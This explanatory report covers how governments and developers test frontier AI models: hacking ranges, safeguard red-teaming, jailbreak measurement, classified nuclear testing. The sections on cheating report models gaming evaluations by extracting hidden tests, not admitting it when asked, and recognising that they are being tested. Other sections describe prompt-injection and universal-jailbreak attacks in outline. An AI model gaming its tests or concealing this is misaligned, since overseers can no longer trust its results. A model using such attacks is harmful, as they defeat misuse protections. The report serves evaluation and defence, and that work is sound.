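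A wider group of governments belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a joint exercise that UK AISI described in July 2025, nine members tested AI agents in two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods as much as to judge the models.

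In a smaller exercise, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) each built their own system to test whether agents leaked data during ordinary office work. None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe in all scenarios. Agents that finished a task often read information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong person, so a test that scored only the finished work would have missed these faults. In the test systems themselves, models playing the human users sometimes swapped roles with the agent, and automated judges interpreted the marking rules differently. An institute working alone could easily mistake such errors for the agent's behaviour.

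The network's best-practice document, which NAAIMES (2026) issued in July, does not cover most of these problems. It excludes safeguard tests and expert assessments. It also excludes tests of agents, though many of its practices apply to them, and refers readers to guidance from NIST, METR and others. Institutes therefore have less shared guidance for testing agents, which worry them most, than for simpler tests.

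In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of running its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the tests examined behaviour, such as flattery, invented facts and willingness to help with misuse, rather than the limits of ability. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. This kept their error rate low but left it unclear how many answers they knew.

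Rival developers have the skill and computing power to test each other's models. Each company, though, knows best how to get good results from its own models, and benefits when its rival's look worse. Testing each other's models can reveal blind spots, but an outsider should judge which model did better.

### UK AISI's hacking tests in 2026

UK AISI tests models' hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. It describes one range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

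Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. But UK AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Its performance was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, so anyone relying on the first result would have underestimated it.

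The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Unlike the earlier ranges, which contained deliberate weaknesses, Zero Energy had no planted attack route. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agent started with no login details and had to take control of the network's research section.

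Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours cited in many headlines was the time of the fastest run. If the attempts were independent, 12 successes in 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

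The models achieved that rate on a range that was easier than the institute intended. An error in a router let the agents reach protected internal systems from the start. The institute had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The range had no human defenders, cloud services or real users. These conditions favoured the attacker, but the agents might have done better still with improved scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide.

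UK AISI called its findings a "floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is right about the models' general ability, since the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools in ways the institute had not seen before. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because a defended network could stop an attack that worked in the test. Another evaluator, Irregular, also found a large improvement in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

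### When a model cheats or recognises the test

Cheating can make a model look more able than it is, the opposite effect to poor elicitation. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task's scope or rules don't allow. In a hacking test, an agent might search the internet for the solution, or attack the software that runs the test instead of the target.

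Every model that UK AISI tested for cheating sometimes tried to cheat without being told to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An automated monitor found these cases and may have missed others. UK AISI also reads the transcripts behind its published results by hand, and says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

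Evaluators can't replace this work by asking models about their behaviour. When the institute asked, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought often didn't mention the cheating either, so evaluators also need a record of each model's actions.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring of cheating can matter. METR gives models more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. In other cases it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the result in three ways:

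| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The first method underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. The third gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding the shortcut may itself take skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

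METR still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures, which an outside test should make unnecessary. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, but this takes time, and UK AISI warns that faster releases may not leave evaluators enough.

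The rate of cheating also depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate on METR's tasks of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffolding, but GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than Sol on UK AISI's hacking tasks. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so evaluators should publish both alongside the rate.

A model may also work out that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and the Singaporean and Korean institutes noticed agents that seemed aware they were in a simulation. These reports don't show that the models were deliberately underperforming, but if they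 were, repeating the same test wouldn't reveal it.

Each available check covers part of the problem. Evaluators can remove names and other clues from the environment, compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, and fine-tune the model to see whether a hidden ability appears. The last two require access that only the developer can provide. Making tests more realistic can also create problems. UK AISI has given agents open internet access because human attackers have it, but this makes it easier for the agents to look up solutions and reach real systems. It did not give agents internet access for Zero Energy.

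### Does better elicitation make models more capable?

Techniques that help an evaluator find an ability can also help a developer sell it. If good elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times the training compute would, a published method could give a developer gains that would otherwise require a much larger training run. UK AISI wants the safety, security and "broader capabilities communities" to share tools and practices, so its methods are bound to reach people trying to build stronger models.

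The leading developers probably learn little from this. They have more staff and computing power than any evaluator, and a commercial reason to improve their own scaffolding. Their customers look for better techniques too. When the American and British institutes tested o1, they expected users to find ways to improve its performance that a short test had missed. If evaluators stopped looking for a model's abilities, developers and users would still find them, but governments would learn of them later.

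Smaller developers and people who adapt models with public weights have more to gain from a free method. The subject also matters, because almost any programmer could work out how to recover from a badly formatted command, but a set of examples that trains a model to plan a biological attack would be dangerous in itself.

Evaluators can therefore publish some things and hold back others. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that developers should share sensitive tests privately with one another, governments and outside evaluators, and perhaps publish a small, partly random selection with transcripts. Outsiders can then check fewer results themselves, and for most tests that loss outweighs the benefit of secrecy. For the few tests whose tools or training examples would directly help an attacker, evaluators can still publish the score, the computing budget, the number of attempts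 and the likely gap, and let another cleared team check the rest.

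## Testing and repairing safeguards against misuse

Capability tests show what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, while safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past them. When testers find a way past a safeguard, the developer fixes the weakness and the testers try again.

### The layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the layered safeguards for a family of models released in July 2026.

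Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Reducing unsafe responses often increases refusals of harmless requests, and vice versa. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of requests for the most dangerous biological help, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. But Sol refused 1.1% of harmless requests about advanced biology, while GPT-5.5 refused 8.3%.

Classifiers check the conversation from outside the model. A fast classifier decides whether the text concerns a dangerous subject. If it does, a slower model works out what kind of threat the answer poses and blocks it if the risk is high. For Sol and a cheaper model, Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the answer is paused until a second check is complete. On deliberately difficult examples, the whole system caught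 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases.

OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately to make their errors less alike. If the two failed independently, about 0.3% of the most dangerous biological requests would get past both (5.2% of 5.7%, though these rates come from different test sets). The true figure for a determined attacker is probably much higher, because attackers search for a request that passes both layers.

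Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. Finding a way past the classifiers usually takes many failed attempts, and each may be flagged. OpenAI can then restrict or ban the account, although a patient attacker may open another.

The last layer is restricted release, which reserves the most sensitive abilities for users the developer has vetted. It is especially useful for controlling access to hacking abilities, because a security engineer and a criminal may type the same request. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes such a limit on GPT-6 Astra. Vetting fails if a thief takes over an approved account, so OpenAI requires individual users of its most capable hacking models to turn on extra account security.

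OpenAI is more concerned about a long series of harmful answers than about a single one. It estimates that an AI agent would need dozens to hundreds of steps to give real help with a serious cyberattack, and an attacker who needed a new way around the safeguards for each step would make slow progress. Testers therefore concentrate on *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that work across a wide range of forbidden requests.

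### UK AISI's five steps

In February 2025, UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposed a procedure for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent. A rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so". The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions about them.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people out altogether, and some keep the other two effective over time.
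3. Gather evidence from red-teaming, existing sets of test questions and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or review the developer's own.
4. Plan regular retests, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that worked at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. Outsiders should be able to criticise this justification, and the developer could publish a redacted version.

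The order of the last two steps means that a developer can't declare its safeguards sufficient based on launch-day results alone. It must first show how it will keep them working. The procedure doesn't cover theft of the model's weights. It also leaves the developer to set the requirement and judge whether it has met it, so a company could pass by choosing an easy requirement.

UK AISI later wrote an example of the justification that step 5 calls for. In it, a hypothetical developer tests each safeguard separately, estimates how much effort an attacker would need to evade it, and combines the results to estimate how much the safeguards would slow attackers down. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes 30 hours of probing, and monitoring bans an account after two hours of probing (both figures are invented). The attacker would then need about 15 accounts. The developer can ask how many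 people in its threat scenario would have the skill and patience for this, which is more useful than asking whether a jailbreak exists.

### The faults that OpenAI repaired in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects.

CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and log into websites for its user. The team used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two conventional software faults that seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined the faults with an attack on the AI itself. About half the time, this let the team control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate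 the user on other websites. OpenAI repaired the faults within one business day.

These faults endangered the product's users. UK AISI looked for ways in which users themselves could misuse the models, and began testing the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. OpenAI gave the institute:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- helpful-only models
- its internal policy on biological misuse
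- the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the option to switch off some protections and test the others separately.

The OpenAI and UK AISI teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of faults. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies. It also retrained parts of its classifiers and began measuring its monitors against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

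Some of the faults were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material enter or leave without passing through the moderation system. Testers have to try the complete product to find such faults. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal them, because it may work perfectly on everything it receives.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end of testing. Universal jailbreaks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off its banning system for the tests.

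### The redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several early versions, on models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They also had documents on the safeguards' design, a list of known weaknesses and access to the classifiers' scores as they worked.

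The testers found that instructions hidden in a text (a *prompt injection*) could mislead the classifiers, and that the classifiers missed some disguised harmful content. They also built a system that improved attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

Anthropic patched the prompt injection faults, but it restructured the safeguards after one of the universal jailbreaks, because that attack had exposed a weakness that other attacks could also exploit. A patch is quicker than a redesign, but attackers may need only a small change to get around it. A redesign, though, can introduce new faults, so testers have to retest parts that had already passed.

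Anthropic doesn't say how long its repairs took, and OpenAI gives a repair time only for the two faults in ChatGPT Agent. Both companies have an interest in showing that the partnership works, but the institutes have confirmed the main points of their accounts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and NIST says that CAISI's work led to concrete improvements. UK AISI later said that its biosecurity tests with the two companies had found "dozens" of faults.

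### Repairs and retests in 2026

In June 2026, a fault in a safeguard led to the withdrawal of a leading model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

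The government was concerned about a jailbreak that Amazon had reported. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that CAISI tested and approved the classifier before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The repair made the product less useful because the new classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide*. Fable 5 reduces the inconvenience by passing blocked requests to an older model.

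The 99% figure applies only to the attack that Amazon reported. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show that such a figure may be a poor guide to how safeguards handle other attacks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced its ability. Under the jailbreak, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks with the original safeguards on and none after the repair.

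Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI worked on fixing the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

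A retest should therefore include the original attack, variations on it, new attacks by people who know about the repair, and a set of harmless requests to measure how much the repair hinders ordinary users. Developers should also keep old attacks and repeat them after each change, since an update can make them work again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions this kind of regression testing.

Testers can do most of this testing after release, but the developer is then less free to change the design. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* makes this point about Claude Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI did not test before its release in September 2026. Only selected American organisations could use the model at first, so fewer people could misuse it while UK AISI had not tested it.

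### Measuring resistance

The simplest measure is the share of attacks that the model refuses. On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker with an 8.5% chance of success per attempt has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The refusal rate also depends on which attacks the developer includes, and it leaves out the classifiers and account bans that real attackers face.

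UK AISI measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak that makes the model answer nearly as well as an unprotected one. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system's safeguards took 10 minutes to defeat and the second's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

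The expert used a publicly known attack on the first system but needed a new one for the second. If someone published that new attack, the next person might also need only 10 minutes. The number of hours therefore measures how hard it is to be the first to find a jailbreak, and it stays meaningful if the developer quickly repairs published attacks.

Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies cites UK AISI figures showing that safeguards took five hours to defeat for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't repair copies it doesn't control.

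Hacking safeguards still performed poorly in the institute's 2026 tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. For GPT-5.6, the closest available equivalent to the 2025 figures is "within hours". The seven-hour result concerned biology, which developers defend most heavily, so the 2026 hacking results don't show that safeguards have stopped improving since then.

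A third measure is how much an attacker must spend. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions in July and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak.

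When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, it could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outside attacker has none of this information. That difference may explain why UK AISI succeeded quickly, while FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 would buy 70 hours of expert work at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour. UK AISI's result shows what a skilled team can find with inside information, while FAR.AI's is closer to what a criminal would pay.

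The hours people need to break a safeguard may soon be a less useful measure of its strength. In February 2026, UK AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Because a program can search unattended, evaluators will need to report computing costs and the number of flagged attempts as well as working time.

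### Government testers, bounties and competitions

Developers can also pay members of the public to report faults through bounty programmes, or let many people attack models in an open competition. Anthropic says that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler faults that take deep technical knowledge to detect.

| Testers | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
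| Government institutes | Knowledge of threats, deep access and time to learn the system | Few staff, and inside information that makes attacks easier than in real life |
| Private red teams | Experience of a developer's earlier models, and automated methods | The developer chooses and pays them |
| Bounty programmes | Many people with different ideas and an ordinary user's access | Payment favours faults that are quick to find and easy to prove |
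| Open competitions | Many attackers try the same tasks, so models can be compared | Entrants pursue points, which may not match the gravest risks |

UK AISI ran a public competition, the Agent Security Challenge, and published a paper on it with the company Gray Swan AI. The institute used attacks from the competition to test whether more capable models resist misuse better, and found that they barely do. Differences in general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort and money a developer puts into them. A small expert team would have struggled to collect enough attacks on enough models to make this comparison.

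A competition might miss an attack like CAISI's on ChatGPT Agent. Each of the two software faults looked harmless alone, so a bounty hunter might have received nothing for reporting one and moved on. CAISI had specialists in both conventional security and AI, and time to combine the faults.

### Estimating how many faults remain

A second team finds faults that the first missed, and the overlap between them gives a clue to how many both missed. Suppose two teams test the same system independently. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team has therefore found 4 of the first team's 12, or one third. If it also found one third of all the faults, there must be about 30:

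12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

Together, the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different faults, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The first team alone would have missed about 18. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch a second time.

With so few faults, the estimate is rough. If the teams had 3 faults in common it would be 40, and with 6 it would be 20. It also rests on several assumptions:

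- The system stays the same while both teams test it. Developers often repair faults between rounds, so the second team can't find them again.
- The teams work independently. If both receive the same list of known weaknesses, they will look in the same places, and the large overlap will make the total seem too small.
- Each team is equally likely to find any fault. In practice some are obvious and others need rare skills.
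- Everyone agrees on what counts as the same fault. Two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit one weakness or two.

The third assumption is the most dangerous one to get wrong. In a system with 10 easy faults and 60 hard ones, two teams might each have a 60% chance of finding any given easy fault and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. Each team would then find 12 faults on average, with about 4 found by both. The formula would estimate a total of about 34 faults, when there are 70.

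The opposite error occurs when teams specialise. If one team examines only the classifiers and the other only the accounts system, they may find no faults in common, and the formula would divide by zero. Developers should still want specialists, because testing is meant to find faults rather than estimate how many there are.

Capture-recapture works better for configuration faults, which are limited in number, than for jailbreaks, which attackers can vary endlessly. Even for configuration faults, partners should treat the estimate as a warning that faults remain, and should not take a low estimate as evidence that the system is safe.

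### Passing a repair to other companies

An attack on one company's model may work on another's. Developers warn each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Developers can also share defences through the Forum, as Anthropic promised to do with its approach to a classifier for nuclear questions in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

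A warning helps only if it arrives before attackers learn of the flaw. In conventional software, a researcher normally tells the maker privately and publishes after the repair. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, publishing it after the first company's repair would expose the others. The researcher has to warn all of them and agree with them on a publication date, which is harder when they don't all belong to a common body.

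Competition law bars rival companies from coordinating prices, dividing up customers or agreeing to restrict what they sell. Sharing a technical description of a fault is unlikely to cause legal trouble. Agreeing that nobody will release a model until everyone has repaired the fault is riskier, because it could look like a joint decision to hold back products. It is legally safer for companies to share the facts and decide separately what to do, even though a joint delay might protect the public better.

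Secrecy is another obstacle. A full report can reveal how a company's defences work, which a rival or a thief could exploit. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report because the full version contains details that would help attackers. Some findings by national security authorities may also be classified. A safety institute that tests several developers can describe a general weakness to each of them without naming the company where it found the weakness, if its agreements allow this.

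The receiving company still has to build its own repair. OpenAI must train its activation classifiers separately for each model, even within the GPT-5.6 family, because the internal patterns differ. A rival could therefore use the description of an attack and a set of test cases, but not the finished classifier. The Forum's agreement also does not ensure that members defend their models equally well. Google helped found the Forum, but more than a year after the agreement, FAR.AI found Gemini 3.1 Pro much cheaper to jailbreak than the models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

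## Working with classified knowledge

A developer can fix a fault in its model only if someone is allowed to tell its staff what the fault is. In nuclear weapons and parts of biology and hacking, the people who know which details are dangerous work for governments that keep those details secret. A weapons designer could see at once from a model's answer whether it would help someone build a bomb, but isn't allowed to explain this to an engineer without clearance. The engineer can ask the model the question but can't judge whether the answer is right.

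Grading a model's answers can reveal classified information. If an official marks ten answers wrong and one right, anyone who reads the grades learns which answer works. The authority therefore has to decide how much of its grading, as well as its knowledge, to share with the developer.

### Clearances, secure rooms and the nuclear rule

A *security clearance* is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. The main American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, grants its own clearances for nuclear information. Investigators look into the applicant's past, finances and foreign contacts, which can take months. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, so many researchers at American AI companies can't apply. Even people with a clearance may see only the classified information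 their work requires.

Testers who handle classified information have to work in approved facilities, where phones stay outside and computers run on networks cut off from the internet. A model that usually runs in a commercial data centre has to run on approved servers instead, and testers may have to work without the developer's usual tools. If a test produces classified answers, the developer's staff can't read the transcripts without a security clearance.

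Most information becomes classified because an official decides to protect something that the government owns or controls. Information about nuclear weapons is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as *Restricted Data*, unless the government has declassified it. The rule applies from the moment the information exists, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the article's author said he had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court decided whether the rule can constitutionally bind private citizens in this way.

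A model trained on public documents might combine them into a design that fits the Act's definition, even if nobody had leaked anything. A company that tested whether its model could produce such a design might create the information that the Act controls. The Act is decades older than these systems, and how it applies to their output is unsettled. A careful developer therefore has a legal as well as a scientific reason to leave this test to the NNSA.

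Biology and hacking have no equivalent rule. Most biological knowledge is in published papers, and the secrets are about threats, such as what a hostile group tried and at which step it failed. In hacking, governments keep secret the software flaws they have found and the design of their own networks. A developer can measure a model's general hacking skill without government help, but only the government can allow the model to be tested against a classified network.

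### How the NNSA and Anthropic built a nuclear classifier

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use the model to help develop weapons. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reports that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

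After a year of this work, the two sides started building a defence. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the NNSA drew on its red-teaming to list signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote these risk indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. With such a list, a developer can recognise suspicious questions without learning the answers. But it applies the indicators less precisely because it doesn't know all the reasons behind them.

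Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. To protect users' conversations and the NNSA's secrets, they tested it on artificial conversations. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds of similar prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. A secure enclave could have hidden each side's files from the other, but Anthropic would still have needed to learn something from the NNSA to build a defence.

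Anthropic announced the classifier's test results on 21 August 2025, the day Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These figures allow a rough check on the claim of zero false alarms. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. Mistakes made up 3.8% of all labels and 5.2% of the labels on harmful prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, about 80 would have been harmless. Zero false alarms on 80 prompts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3.7%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts, similar to what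 real users write, with no false alarms.

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other monitoring, and found that real users wrote things the test had not covered. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed the news. Anthropic corrected these labels with *hierarchical summarisation*, in which a system reviews many flagged conversations together. The added context showed that they were harmless.

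The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is good evidence that it works on live traffic, though the prompts were deliberately alarming and a real proliferator would try to sound like a student. Anthropic's account doesn't include a false-alarm rate for live use or a count of genuine attempts.

Little is public about the classifier's later history. Anthropic hoped that other developers would use its approach to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Harris and Cho record in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order may have interrupted the NNSA's tests, since the agency tested Claude by using it.

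### Why most alarms are false

A classifier that is right almost every time can still be wrong in most of its alarms, because harmful conversations are so rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. All these figures are assumptions. The share of alarms that are real is

(100 × 0.95) / (100 × 0.95 + 9,999,900 × 0.001) = 95 / 10,095,

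or about 0.9%. For each real alarm there are about 105 false ones. If the false-alarm rate were 3.7%, the most that Anthropic's test could rule out, about 370,000 false alarms would surround the same 95 real ones.

A second stage of review has to remove most of the false alarms without losing the real ones. The last row of the table assumes that this stage clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones.

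| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Left after second-stage review | About 90 | About 100 | 47% |

A person spending five minutes on each conversation would need about 840 hours to read everything the classifier flagged, and about 16 hours to read what remained after the second stage. Someone reading everything the classifier flagged would also see more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, and could easily get used to clearing them.

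The second stage can reach such figures only if it uses information that the classifier lacks, because running a similar classifier again would repeat many of the same mistakes. Anthropic's summaries helped because they put conversations side by side, and an account's history can help in the same way. For example, twenty questions that follow the order of a weapons programme are much stronger evidence than a single question about uranium enrichment, which proves little.

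Looking at whole accounts also makes up for checking only part of the traffic. A developer that checked 10% of conversations would catch only about 10 of the 100 harmful ones. But if each harmful conversation had the same independent chance of being checked and flagged, a user who had 20 of them would have about an 86% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

In some cases the indicators won't show whether a question is dangerous, and only a cleared specialist can tell. The partners need to agree beforehand on who that specialist is, how much of a user's conversation the company may pass on, and what the specialist may say in reply. Without an agreement, the company has to choose between ignoring a serious warning and giving a government agency the private conversations of people who are probably innocent.

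### Classified testing in the United States and Britain

The NNSA's project involved one agency and one company. To involve more agencies, the American institute set up the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency, or NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The members share expertise and equipment, develop tests together, and carry out joint red-teaming and risk assessments in areas from nuclear security to conventional military power.

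The national laboratories supply scientists who already hold clearances and work in secure buildings. They helped build the nuclear classifier, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) described the taskforce as a chance for specialists to evaluate models before deployment. CAISI chairs the taskforce and deals with the companies. Its agreements with developers provide for testing in classified environments, and NIST says that evaluators from other agencies may take part. A developer can therefore deal with one office instead of ten, while each agency keeps its classified information to itself.

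In June 2026 the US government gave intelligence agencies the lead role in testing AI models' hacking ability. The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring that ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

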